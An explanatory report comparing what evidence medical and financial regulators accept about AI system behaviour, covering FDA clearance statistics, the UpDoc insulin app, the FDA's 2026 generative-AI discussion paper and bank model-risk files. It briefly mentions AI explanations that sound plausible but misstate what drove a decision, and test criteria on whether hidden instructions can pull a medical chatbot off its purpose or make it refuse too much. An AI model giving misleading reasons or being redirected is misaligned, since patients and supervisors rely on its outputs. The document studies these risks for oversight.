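# What evidence financial and health regulators accept about how an AI system behaves

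## What regulators decide and what they can ask to see

Regulators of medicine and finance judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans, advise patients, score borrowers or flag fraud. Their evidence includes test results, clinical studies, records of how a company built and checked a system, explanations of individual outputs, supervised trials, and reports of what happened once the system was in use. How much evidence is enough depends on the decision, and health and financial regulators make different decisions. A health regulator usually decides whether a company may sell a particular product for a particular purpose. A financial regulator mostly decides whether a firm may do business, and then holds the firm responsible for the models it uses.

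### Authorising a medical product

A health regulator judges a product against its intended purpose, which is the use its maker states for it ("intended use" in American texts). The intended purpose also determines whether medical device law applies at all. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains that AI counts as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Software that types up a consultation may therefore fall outside the rules, while software that listens to the same consultation and suggests a diagnosis falls inside them, even if both run on the same underlying model. The intended purpose also limits what a piece of evidence can support. Evidence that a system reliably finds strokes on adults' scans does little to support selling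 it for use in children.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision and demands more for riskier devices. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes three classes. Class III includes implants, life-sustaining devices and devices that could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Their makers need premarket approval and must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. Most class II devices need only a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technology and, where necessary, performance tests. A novel device with no such predecessor can use the De Novo route if the FDA's standard controls, with or without special ones, are enough to keep it reasonably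 safe and effective. Some class I and class II devices need no submission at all.

Every application for premarket approval includes clinical evidence, but only some 510(k) and De Novo applications do. Two AI products can therefore both be sold legally in the US with very different amounts of evidence behind them. The FDA also warns that a company's entry in its register of device makers is not clearance or approval. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no expectations about evidence.

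In Great Britain, the MHRA leaves much of the examination of medical devices before sale to Approved Bodies, which it designates. Their work varies with the class of device and the route the maker chooses, according to the MHRA's *Approved bodies for medical devices*. An Approved Body may read the full design dossier, test a sample from production, or assess the maker's quality system, and it can audit the maker unannounced. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lets the maker put the UKCA mark on the device and sell it. The MHRA audits the Approved Bodies and observes some of their assessments. Most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, do not need an Approved Body's certificate. The MHRA's *Medical devices: how to comply with the legal requirements* exempts those that are non-sterile and have no measuring function, although the maker must still register them.

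### Supervising a financial firm

A bank needs a licence to operate, but after that it generally chooses its own models. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms and markets to protect consumers, the integrity of the financial system and competition. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. A large British bank answers to both. The FCA is concerned with how the bank treats people whose loans it refuses, while the PRA is concerned with whether the loans it makes could cause it to fail. Neither regulator normally has to approve a new credit-scoring model before the bank uses it.

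Most financial authorities had not written separate regulations for AI when Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues surveyed the field in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024). Authorities generally apply the same rules whatever tools a firm uses, and hold its board and senior management ultimately accountable for the results. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has since issued guidelines specifically on AI risk. They cover every financial institution in the country and take effect on 7 October 2027, as Xinhua reported in *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Under the guidelines, a firm is also responsible for third-party AI in the services it delivers, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

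The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which share the supervision of American banks, revised their joint guidance on model risk management in April 2026. Model risk management is the governance, documentation, independent checking and monitoring that financial supervisors expect for models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes each bank responsible for finding practices that suit its own risks. The agencies will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act where poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

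The split between products and firms affects when evidence exists and who holds it. The maker of a higher-risk medical device assembles a file before the first sale and sends it to a body that can block the sale. A bank keeps its file in-house, and a supervisor may request it months or years after the bank began using the model to make decisions, or may never ask for it.

Finance does require advance permission for a few uses. The main one is calculating capital, the funds from its owners that a bank must have in place to absorb losses. Under the international Basel rules, a bank may use its own models to calculate part of this requirement only if its supervisor agrees. Supervisors are cautious because a bank benefits when its model underestimates losses, since it can then hold less capital. When the Basel Committee first allowed such models, it warned that a "black box" that staff do not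 understand well gives no confidence in the estimates, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues recount in *Managing explanations* (2025). Later rules withdrew the most advanced options for certain kinds of risk and set lower limits on the numbers the models produce. Even so, banks such as Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo have used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

### Sandboxes, pilots and live testing

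AI systems often go through a trial between the laboratory and full use, and regulators have several names for it. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes under looser rules. Live testing is a trial with real customers or in real operations while a regulator observes. "Pilot" is the vaguest term and can mean any small first deployment, with or without a regulator present.

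A sandbox can run without real customers or patients. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones) for early experiments. The MHRA's AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, examined some of its products only in simulation. By contrast, the FCA says its AI Live Testing scheme takes firms that have a mature prototype and are ready to put it in front of customers. Towers (2026), writing for the FCA in *AI Live Testing*, says that the risks and benefits of AI make sense only in the context of a specific use. The "system" on trial therefore includes the people who check its outputs, the controls on its inputs and outputs, and the setting in which the firm deploys it, as well as the model.

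A place in a trial is not an approval, which is a legal decision that lets a maker sell a product for its intended purpose. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* describe the scheme as exploratory and exclude auditing and technical certification from it. The FCA expects firms to already have any licence their activity needs. It may give a participating firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule for it, and may end the firm's participation at any time it chooses. A cohort runs for about six months. The scheme is itself a pilot, and on its page for *AI Live Testing* (2025) the FCA promises an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

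The line between trial and approval may become less clear in British medicine. In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged authorisations, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. A new AI model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation if it performed well. The government and the MHRA will respond formally to the proposals, according to the agency's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

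### Outcomes, process and reasons

Whatever the regulator is deciding, evidence can bear on claims about outcomes (what the system did), process (how people built and governed it) or reasons (why it gave a particular output). The share of strokes that a system missed is an outcome. Who chose the training data, who checked the work and what they did when they found a fault are part of the process. One document can contain more than one kind of evidence. A validation report, for example, describes checks on whether the system does what it is meant to do, ideally carried out by people who did not build it. Its error rates are evidence about outcomes, while its account of who ran the tests and how independent they were is evidence about process.

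Displayed reasoning is the set of steps or the rationale that a system shows for its answer. It may be one line in a letter or, with a language model, a chain of thought, which is the text the model writes on the way to its answer. Explainability is the extent to which somebody can explain a system's output to a given person. An explanation that satisfies a borrower may be useless to a supervisor, so Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that the answer to "is this model explainable?" will in many cases be "yes, to a certain extent".

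An explanation is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. Suppose a lender's system marks an applicant down because of the hour at which the application arrived. A letter that gave this reason would be faithful, but most readers would think it absurd, while one that cited the applicant's debts would sound sensible but be untrue. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list these as separate weaknesses of explanation techniques: explanations may fail to represent the model's actual decision, and misleading ones can look plausible. They add that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

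### One refused loan, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan and prints a letter explaining that the applicant's income was £30,000 and that the bank would have made an offer if it had been £45,000. (The figures come from a specimen explanation that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote.) The applicant complains, and a financial supervisor asks the bank for whatever evidence it has.

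The bank might first produce a test record comparing the system's predictions with what borrowers went on to do, a comparison that the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies call outcomes analysis. If the system gave 1,000 past borrowers a 5% chance of default and 52 of them defaulted, the supervisor would learn that the predictions were about right on average for people of that kind. A further breakdown could show whether the system refuses some groups more often than others. But this complaint concerns a refusal, and the bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, so it does not know how many of those it refused would have repaid. An accurate average also does not show whether the system treated this one applicant correctly.

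A governance file would instead record why the bank built or bought the system, what data it chose, the assumptions and known limitations, who was responsible, and what the validator found. The supervisor might discover that a validator had warned that there was little data on self-employed applicants and that a manager had approved the system anyway. If the bank bought the system, the file may lack the code and training data, which suppliers often do not share. The supervisor could use the file to judge how carefully the bank had acted, but that alone would not show whether a lending decision was right, since a careful bank can still refuse a good borrower.

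The printed reasons show what the bank told its customer, which matters in itself to a regulator of conduct. In this case the supervisor can also partly check whether they are true, because the letter's claim can be tested. The bank can run the application again with the income changed to £45,000 and everything else the same. If the system still refuses, the letter was wrong. If the system makes an offer, the claim about income holds but may be incomplete, because a different postcode might also have turned the refusal into an offer, and the letter did not mention postcodes.

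The supervisor would also want to know where the sentence came from. If the system is a decision tree, a chain of if-then rules, the bank can read the reason from the path the application took, so the explanation is the calculation itself. With a more complex model, the bank may have used feature attribution, a method that scores how much each input contributed to an output. The reason is then an estimate made afterwards by a second procedure. Or a language model may have written the letter, with or without access to what drove the score. The source of the sentence also affects which rules apply. The American guidance of 2026 covers conventional statistical models and non-generative AI but excludes generative AI, so it could cover a bank's scoring model but not the program that words its refusals.

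The three sets of papers need not agree. The letter may state the wrong reason for a refusal even if the predictions were accurate and the file is complete. It may also give the system's real reasons, and those reasons may be bad.

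## Test results and clinical studies for medical AI

The FDA grants premarket approval only if it finds reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. For 510(k) clearance, the maker needs to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the "predicate". The new device may differ technically from the predicate if the differences raise no new issues of safety or effectiveness and tests show that it is as safe and effective. A maker can therefore get clearance by matching the predicate, without showing that patients do better with either device.

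Nearly all medical AI in the United States has come through the 510(k) route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined every AI-enabled device that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Of the 903 devices, 877 had a 510(k) clearance, 22 had used the De Novo route and two had premarket approval. Each newly cleared device can become a predicate for later products. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) argues that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next, because each device has to match only the one before it. FDA rules allow a maker to cite a predicate that another company has voluntarily recalled.

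### The evidence behind devices already on sale

Windecker and colleagues read the documents the FDA had posted for each device and noted whether they reported a clinical performance study, a test of how well the device diagnosed or predicted. They found one for 505 devices (56%). The makers of 218 devices (24%) stated that they had done no such study, and the makers of the other 180 did not specify.

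Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning researchers ran the system on scans or records that hospitals had already collected. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. The makers gave no design for the remaining 259. So 2.4% of the devices with a reported study, and 1.3% of all 903 devices, had a randomised trial.

A retrospective study can be good evidence of accuracy. If radiologists have already agreed which of 1,000 scans show a stroke, the maker can count how many of those strokes the software finds. But this count cannot show how doctors would respond to the alerts. They might treat patients sooner, or start ignoring the software after too many false alarms. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients or clinicians get the system, so they can attribute a later difference in results between the groups to the system.

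Accuracy figures were often missing too. Windecker and colleagues found sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, for 183 of the 505 devices, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, for 176. Many of the figures were above 80%, but makers often did not describe clearly which patients they had tested, which can affect how useful a figure is. For example, in a specialist clinic where half of 1,000 patients have the condition, a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% would flag 500 patients, of whom 450 have it. In a screening programme where 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, the same system would flag 108 people, of whom 9 have it.

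The studies also tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an analysis of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, found a sample size for fewer than half of them, with a median of 300. Suppose that 30 of 300 patients have the condition and the system finds 27. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%, so the system could be a good deal worse than it looks. Dividing those 30 patients by age or sex leaves too few in each group to say much, and most makers reported no such breakdown anyway. (This analysis found six randomised trials, so it agrees with Windecker and colleagues that they are rare.)

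Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. Only 30% of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the rest. Hardware may explain part of this difference, so it doesn't show that skipping a study leads to recalls. Two-thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with about a quarter of the others, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

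In a newer count, Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence that patients had benefited. They searched for registered clinical trials linked to the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found trials for 34 devices. Companies had sponsored 32 of these trials. In 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Only three trials had a main measure that affects patients directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices, the researchers found three trials of any kind.

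The "3" in that paper's title is better read as a minimum. The researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and searched for publications by device name, so they would have missed any trial that neither method could connect to a device. The FDA's reviewers may also have seen unpublished data, as may be true of the devices in Windecker and colleagues' study. These counts are therefore a better measure of what a hospital or a patient can check than of what the FDA knew when it made its decisions.

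Not every device needs a trial with deaths as its main outcome. For software that measures the width of an artery, close agreement with expert measurements may be enough for a buyer. The case for a trial is stronger when a company claims its product improves care, or when patients will act on the output without going through a clinician.

### UpDoc's insulin software

UpDoc, a conversational diabetes app, won clearance without a clinical study. Its maker submitted it in September 2025, and the FDA (2025) cleared it less than three months later, in a letter of 23 December, for prescription use by adults with type 2 diabetes. Its predicate was the d-Nav System, an older program that also calculates insulin doses. Although neither product assesses the lungs, both belong to the class II category "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator".

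A clinician first sets up a treatment plan in a web portal, specifying the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing them into the app or by talking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent". The software then calculates the next dose from the plan and passes it on. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, a single adjustment cannot change the dose by more than 20%, so it could raise a dose of 20 units to 24 at most.

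The agent cannot make its own diagnosis. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or telling the patient to eat something sweet. For any other symptom, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

In the summary that the FDA published with its letter, the company lists tests of the software, its cybersecurity and human factors (whether the intended users can operate it safely), and states that it did no clinical testing. In the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA's reviewers marked clinical studies "not applicable" but found the human-factors studies adequate. Those studies included clinicians, as well as patients with varying experience of technology and of managing diabetes, and the reviewers concluded that people could use the app without errors that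 would compromise their safety. The reviewers also accepted the company's software documents, which had to meet the requirements for software of "major" concern because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm.

This is reasonable evidence for the dose calculation. A fixed rule gives the same dose whenever it receives the same inputs, so engineers can test it thoroughly without patients. The agent's conversation with the patient is harder to judge. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the agent records 150, the protocol will correctly apply its rule to the wrong number. The 20% limit would reduce the harm from one such mistake but would not prevent the mistake. Neither published summary gives an error rate for readings that patients enter by voice or chat, or the number of people in the human-factors studies.

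The two summaries do not mention a language model either, so it is harder to say whether the FDA has already authorised a device that uses generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, says that it has. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives UpDoc as an example of a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision, with "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". If that is right, at least one authorised device uses generative AI, though only for conversation. The software the FDA cleared takes UpDoc's doses from the clinician's plan, so UpDoc is not a precedent for letting a language model choose a treatment.

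Along with the app, the FDA cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may make later without a new submission. The company may add languages, insulin products, ways of entering data, and features such as carbohydrate counting. But the FDA requires every change to keep the dosing logic deterministic, and data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

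### What the FDA proposed in August 2026

Many companies want to sell products that have fewer constraints than UpDoc and give medical advice in the model's own words. The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is about how to evaluate such products. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Innolitics quotes the paper at length and describes its contents in detail.

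A program that looks for strokes on scans gives one of a few outputs, and its maker can test it on a large set of similar images. A patient, however, can type anything into a chatbot. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is concerned such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so the agency is looking at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

#### Two scales of risk

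The FDA would first rate each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. Functions at the lowest level provide information that does not point to any action, such as a heart disease risk score. Those at the second level provide information that directs an action, such as advice to go to an emergency department. Functions at the third level act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the highest level act alone. The second scale measures how serious the consequences could be if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA would expect more evidence as a function rises on either scale.

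The paper's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show why the FDA wants both scales. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, but advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high risk even though the device only supplies information. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as lower risk than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

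Makers could not lower a product's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that plainly directs the patient to do something. The FDA would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, because a chat can move from general information to instructions. A patient-facing product might rank higher than the same product for doctors, since patients are less able to check the answer. The FDA would also treat unnecessary alarm as a harm, so sending everybody to hospital would not count as safe.

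#### Ten things to test

The maker would then run many tests without patients. The FDA suggests ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The table follows Innolitics' list.

| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Whether the device spots an emergency in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
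| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether manipulation, hidden instructions or a long chat can draw it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Whether it sounds sure when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, and patients who need different treatment |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Whether it asks the right follow-up questions and considers enough diagnoses |
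| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether patients can understand it, and whether it encourages them to trust it too readily |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Whether answers hold up over repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
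| Agentic conduct | Acting through other tools | Safe planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

None of these elements requires a check on the reasoning that a model displays. The closest is the element on gathering and analysing information, which covers premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis too soon. A grader could judge much of that from the device's questions and answers, without reading the model's reasoning. The approach therefore mostly assesses outcomes, such as whether the device notices a heart attack.

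The maker would have to test the product that users will see, with its instructions, filters and other software in place. A high score for the underlying model would not be enough. The FDA also sees problems with public benchmarks. A model may have been trained on the questions and answers, so its score partly reflects memory. A test may be so easy that all current models score near the top. Its questions may also poorly represent the patients who will use the device.

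The FDA's proposed principles also cover how answers are graded. Makers would set their methods and passing scores in advance, and would use rubrics based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts. Graders would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the model. The FDA says this would also apply to language models used as graders, so it is at least considering allowing them.

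Innolitics, which has argued for machine graders since 2024, welcomes this because doctors' time is expensive. It suggests that doctors could mark, say, 1,000 reports and a language model trained on their marks could grade the remaining 9,000. Innolitics would also check the model's grading against a sample that humans had marked. That check is essential because even a grader from a different company may have been trained on much of the same text as the device it is marking, and could share the device's mistakes. Comparing its grades with doctors' marks might reveal them.

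#### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not establish how a device will perform in real clinical use. It therefore lists five ways to confirm the results, which become more rigorous and expose patients to the device more as they go on:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on inputs that real patients have already supplied, adding synthetic ones where data are scarce.
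2. In a shadow deployment, the device works on live cases but its outputs stay hidden from the people providing care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors assess how the device handled real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from it.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow what happens when people use the device.

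A device's place on the two risk scales would determine how much confirmation it needed, so not every device would need a prospective study. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release.

When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. A device that missed two important diagnoses in every hundred would fail against a panel that missed none, but would look good compared with a typical doctor who missed five. The FDA also concedes that these studies might not be large enough to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how makers should set the sample size. As the earlier example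 of 30 patients shows, a study can easily be too small to tell a good device from a mediocre one.

#### A file for the underlying model

Most companies that make medical products with generative AI build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another developer, and may know little about how that developer trained it. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of people, its safeguards and how the developer would announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file, with the developer's permission, without seeing it.

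The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) also notes. Filing is voluntary, which is the scheme's weak point. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make the scheme useful. A developer that earns most of its money outside medicine may see little reason to hand over its training records so that a small device company can win a clearance. But device makers could prefer suppliers that file, and Innolitics expects some developers to treat filing as a selling point.

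### What the FDA heard back

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). In early November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA plans to develop policy on the subject.

One of the more detailed comments, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, health systems and developers of foundation models. The Chamber supports using the two scales to manage risk and decide how much evidence to ask for. It does not want them to become a de facto system of device classes, since the law already determines a device's class and its route to market. It also wants the FDA to decide first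 whether software is a medical device at all, because American law excludes some kinds, including certain tools that let a clinician independently review the basis for their recommendations.

The Chamber's most practical objection is that nobody can yet place a device on the scales consistently. The FDA explains that a disclaimer does not make advice less directive, but it gives makers no test for deciding which advice is directive. Companies could therefore describe nearly identical products differently, and FDA reviewers could disagree about how to place them. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also worries that if a small change of wording moved a product into a much more demanding category, companies would design around the boundary and give less thought to the actual risk.

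UpDoc is hard to place on the risk grid. It tells patients how much insulin to take, which the FDA's example puts near the high end. But a fixed protocol calculates the dose, and the conversational part mainly collects information. A reviewer who looked at the whole product would place it higher than one who looked only at the conversational function. The FDA says it would score individual functions, but a misheard glucose reading in one function leads directly to a wrong dose in another.

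The Chamber disagrees with the FDA more directly about patient-facing products. It argues that regulators should not presume these products are riskier, and should consider what steps separate the output from treatment. An app that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a medicine today, which is a good reason not to treat all such products alike. But this difference does not resolve the FDA's concern that patients often cannot spot a mistake when no clinician is involved.

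The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency". It thinks a general certificate of competence would suggest that the system has abilities like a person's. It would rather have makers name the particular tasks a device should perform, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising an urgent case, and show where the device does and doesn't perform them reliably.

### Examining a device like a doctor

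The FDA says that the way physicians are trained and evaluated inspired its approach "at a high level", and the comparison is somewhat persuasive. Medical schools don't test students on every patient they might meet, so examiners set a sample of questions, watch the student with patients, and trust that someone who handles the sample well will handle similar cases well. The FDA reasons that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every case either.

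With students, that trust rests on long experience of how human abilities go together. A doctor who can work out a child's dose can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms, and will not change the answer because a colleague has reworded the question. A language model may do the harder task and fail the easier one, or give different answers on different days. The FDA's list therefore includes repeated runs, rewordings and unit conversions, which would not merit much space in a doctor's final exam. A score good enough to license a person does not automatically mean that a device is safe, because the examiner can assume much less about what the exam did not test.

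A fault in a popular device can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas a doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients. A device can also change overnight, unlike a doctor's knowledge, because the developer of its foundation model can update the model without the device maker having asked. The FDA raises this possibility and suggests that makers could run the benchmarks again after a change. Retesting a device is easier than re-examining a doctor, since the full set of benchmarks can be run every night.

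A more serious objection is that exam scores may not predict what happens when ordinary people use the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested this in a randomised study at the University of Oxford with 1,298 participants in the UK. Each participant received a description of a medical situation and had to say what condition might be causing it and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and the rest to a control group that could use any source they liked.

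When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details when describing the problem, and some did not use a correct suggestion from the model. The models alone did much worse at choosing what to do, averaging 56.3% correct, and participants who used them scored below 44.2%. A good benchmark would therefore have revealed part of the failure, but not most of the failure to identify conditions. The researchers also had language models play the patients, but these simulations did not predict how real people would do.

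Those three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A newer model may ask more questions before it answers, and a company can design a product for patients to do so. The participants were also imagining an illness. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a product on sale today. But the study does show that people may not benefit from using a system that can answer correctly on its own, and a better exam score alone is no assurance that a newer product has solved this problem.

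Clinical confirmation, which the FDA proposed in addition to benchmarks, only partly addresses this problem, because several of its five methods would miss it. A retrospective evaluation uses words that patients have already written, so it cannot show how they would respond to the device's next question. In a shadow deployment, nobody sees the device's output, so the test cannot show whether patients would misunderstand it. Doctors who adjudicate cases may give full marks to advice that the patient then ignores. Actors do hold a conversation with the device, but an actor who has rehearsed a list of symptoms may mention all of them, whereas many of the Oxford participants did not.

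The maker of a device that advises patients directly should have to test it with ordinary people and record what they decide to do. The test need not be long or dangerous. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios, so no one's health depended on the result, and they still found a failure that was not apparent from the high scores. The FDA already asks for similar human-factors tests, as it did with UpDoc. A maker could extend those tests to check whether patients understand the app's advice and act on it sensibly, as well as whether they can operate it.

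Tests on written scenarios cannot show whether patients end up healthier. That requires observing the product in real care. In September 2026, the MHRA's independent commission recommended staged authorisations, which would make such observation part of the approval process. However, the first patients would be using a product before that evidence existed.

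## Validation and governance records in finance

A bank usually needs no approval for a new credit-scoring model, but it should be able to show a supervisor on request which models it uses, what each is for, who checked it and how accurate its predictions were. Supervisors expect much the same of insurers. They developed these expectations for statistical models that a specialist could read line by line, and must now decide how far to rely on the same records for systems that nobody can read this way.

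### A file on one credit-scoring model

Suppose an American bank with $40 billion in assets builds a machine-learning model that uses several hundred facts about each personal loan applicant to estimate the chance that they will default within a year. In their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies describe the records a well-run bank would keep on such a model.

The file starts with a risk rating and an entry in the bank's model inventory, a list of the models it is using or developing. The rating reflects how complex the model is, how many assumptions it makes, how much business depends on it and what the bank uses it for. A model used for $3 billion of lending would rate high. One that forecasts calls to a help desk would rate low, and the bank might only list it and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something more important. The agencies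 also recommend assessing models together. If the scoring model and the loss-forecasting model both use data from one credit bureau, an error in that data would affect both.

The model inventory can leave out some of the rules that decide a loan. The agencies do not count fixed rules as models when they are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. For example, if a bank automatically refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than six months, it may not need to list that rule, even if the rule causes more refusals than the score does.

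The developers then write down the model's purpose, data, assumptions and limits. They might state that the model predicts default within twelve months on unsecured loans to salaried borrowers, and that it was trained on data from 2022 to 2024, when American unemployment was low. A reader would know not to rely on it in a recession without further checks. If the sales department later wanted to use it for small-business loans, the statement of purpose would show that this was a new use, and the agencies recommend considering additional analysis for new uses.

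The file also includes the developers' test results. An out-of-sample test uses loans that the developers kept out of the training data. An out-of-time test uses loans from a different period and is usually harder to pass. A model that does well out of sample but poorly out of time has probably picked up patterns that did not last.

Someone else then has to look for faults, which the agencies call "effective challenge". This requires people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. With a simple model, a validator can check whether the weight on each factor makes sense in theory. This is hard with hundreds of interacting inputs, so the 2026 guidance says that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical.

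In this case the validator might build a traditional scorecard with twelve factors from the same data. They could take pairs of past borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, and count how often each model rated the defaulter as riskier. If the new model got 81% of the pairs right and the scorecard got 79%, the validator could fairly ask whether a gain of two percentage points justified giving up a model that anyone could check by hand. The validator would raise this question in the validation report, and the bank would answer it in its approval paper. Validation and approval generally happen before the model is first used. If the bank urgently needs to start sooner, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

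Once the loans have run for a year, the bank can compare the predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave 2,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, so the bank expected about 60 defaults, but 84 occurred. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6, and chance would seldom produce more than 75 defaults. In that case, 84 would suggest that the model underestimates the risk of lending to this group. But a factory closure or a rise in interest rates can cause many borrowers to default together, so the bank would have to find out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusual.

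The bank cannot wait a year for every warning, so its monitoring plan also covers changes in its applicants, products and market. The plan should include the steps the bank will take if results cross a threshold, such as adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

The file also records who is responsible for the model. The American agencies recommend policies that identify those people for each stage, from development to monitoring. Internal audit checks whether they did their jobs, without repeating the validation. In the UK, the PRA also expects a bank, under its 2023 principles, to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk, and regulators can hold that manager personally to account.

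### What the file can establish

These records mostly show how carefully the bank looked for faults. A file is more convincing if it includes unfavorable findings, such as a validator's refusal to approve a model until the developers had more data. A long run of unconditional approvals could mean that the models were excellent or that the validators wanted to avoid conflict with the developers. To find out which, a supervisor can interview the validators or have the bank rerun the tests.

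The agencies acknowledge that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and that a sound model with accurate outputs is still risky if staff misuse it.

Outcomes analysis comes closest to evidence of behaviour, but it leaves out applicants the bank refused. The bank could learn about them by lending to a small random sample of them, but it would have to accept some extra losses. The American guidance does not call for such a test.

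### The main texts compared

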